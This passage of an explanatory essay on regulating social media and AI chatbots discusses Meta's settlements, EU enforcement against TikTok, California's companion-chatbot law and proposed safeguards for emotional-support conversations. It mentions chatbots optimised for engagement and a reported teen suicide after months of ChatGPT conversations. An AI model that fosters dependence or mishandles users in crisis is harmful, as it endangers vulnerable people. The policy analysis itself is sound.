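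The result could affect thousands of similar lawsuits. It would take 2,000 such verdicts, at $6 million each, to match the $12 billion Meta has guaranteed to the states. The second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled during jury selection, and its *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled a few days later.

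The federal judge approved the states' settlement after pressing the lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. With a separate agreement in Texas, Meta may pay about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, welcomed what he called Meta's decision "to accept responsibility", but the company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Meta agreed to change its apps, but the settlement leaves open whether it was to blame. The agreement may be good for teenagers who use Instagram in the future, but it does less for those who say the app has already harmed them. Individuals and school districts can still pursue their own claims.

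The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to users' well-being, and to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules, without having to show that the platform harmed a particular person. It opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta in May. That August, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw a scheme that rewarded European users of its Lite app for tasks such as watching videos.

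In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main app breaks the law because of features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, which fits the company's own test results. TikTok could contest these findings before any final decision. The European approach holds a company responsible for failing to look for risks, or for finding them and doing too little. It doesn't require anyone to trace a child's lost sleep to a single feature, which is often impossible when many small changes have contributed.

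California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. They must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or for $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has had a similar law since November 2025. An earlier draft of the Californian bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that provision, so the Californian law largely leaves engagement optimisation unregulated.

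Shi and colleagues think the law should clearly cover general-purpose assistants too. About 3% of conversations with assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support, which amounts to a very large number. Shi and colleagues also cite the Senate testimony of the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. One family's account can't show how often chatbots contribute to such deaths, but it is a good reason to extend safeguards beyond products sold as companions.

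Shi and colleagues propose that an assistant should tell users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support, and regularly encourage them to talk to a friend or a professional as well. Both measures would be cheap, though people may learn to click past such messages, as teenagers apparently did with TikTok's prompt. They also want regulators to separate emotional support from engagement metrics altogether. This would address the designer's objective itself, but it would be hard to enforce. A company could remove message counts from its training and still release whichever version brought the most people back, so an inspector would need to see how the company chose between versions.

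Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*. A fairly safe early step would be to make companies record what they measured before each release and show the records to an inspector. This wouldn't commit anyone to a particular design, and if an assistant or a feed later proved harmful, the records would make it much easier to establish who had known about the harm.
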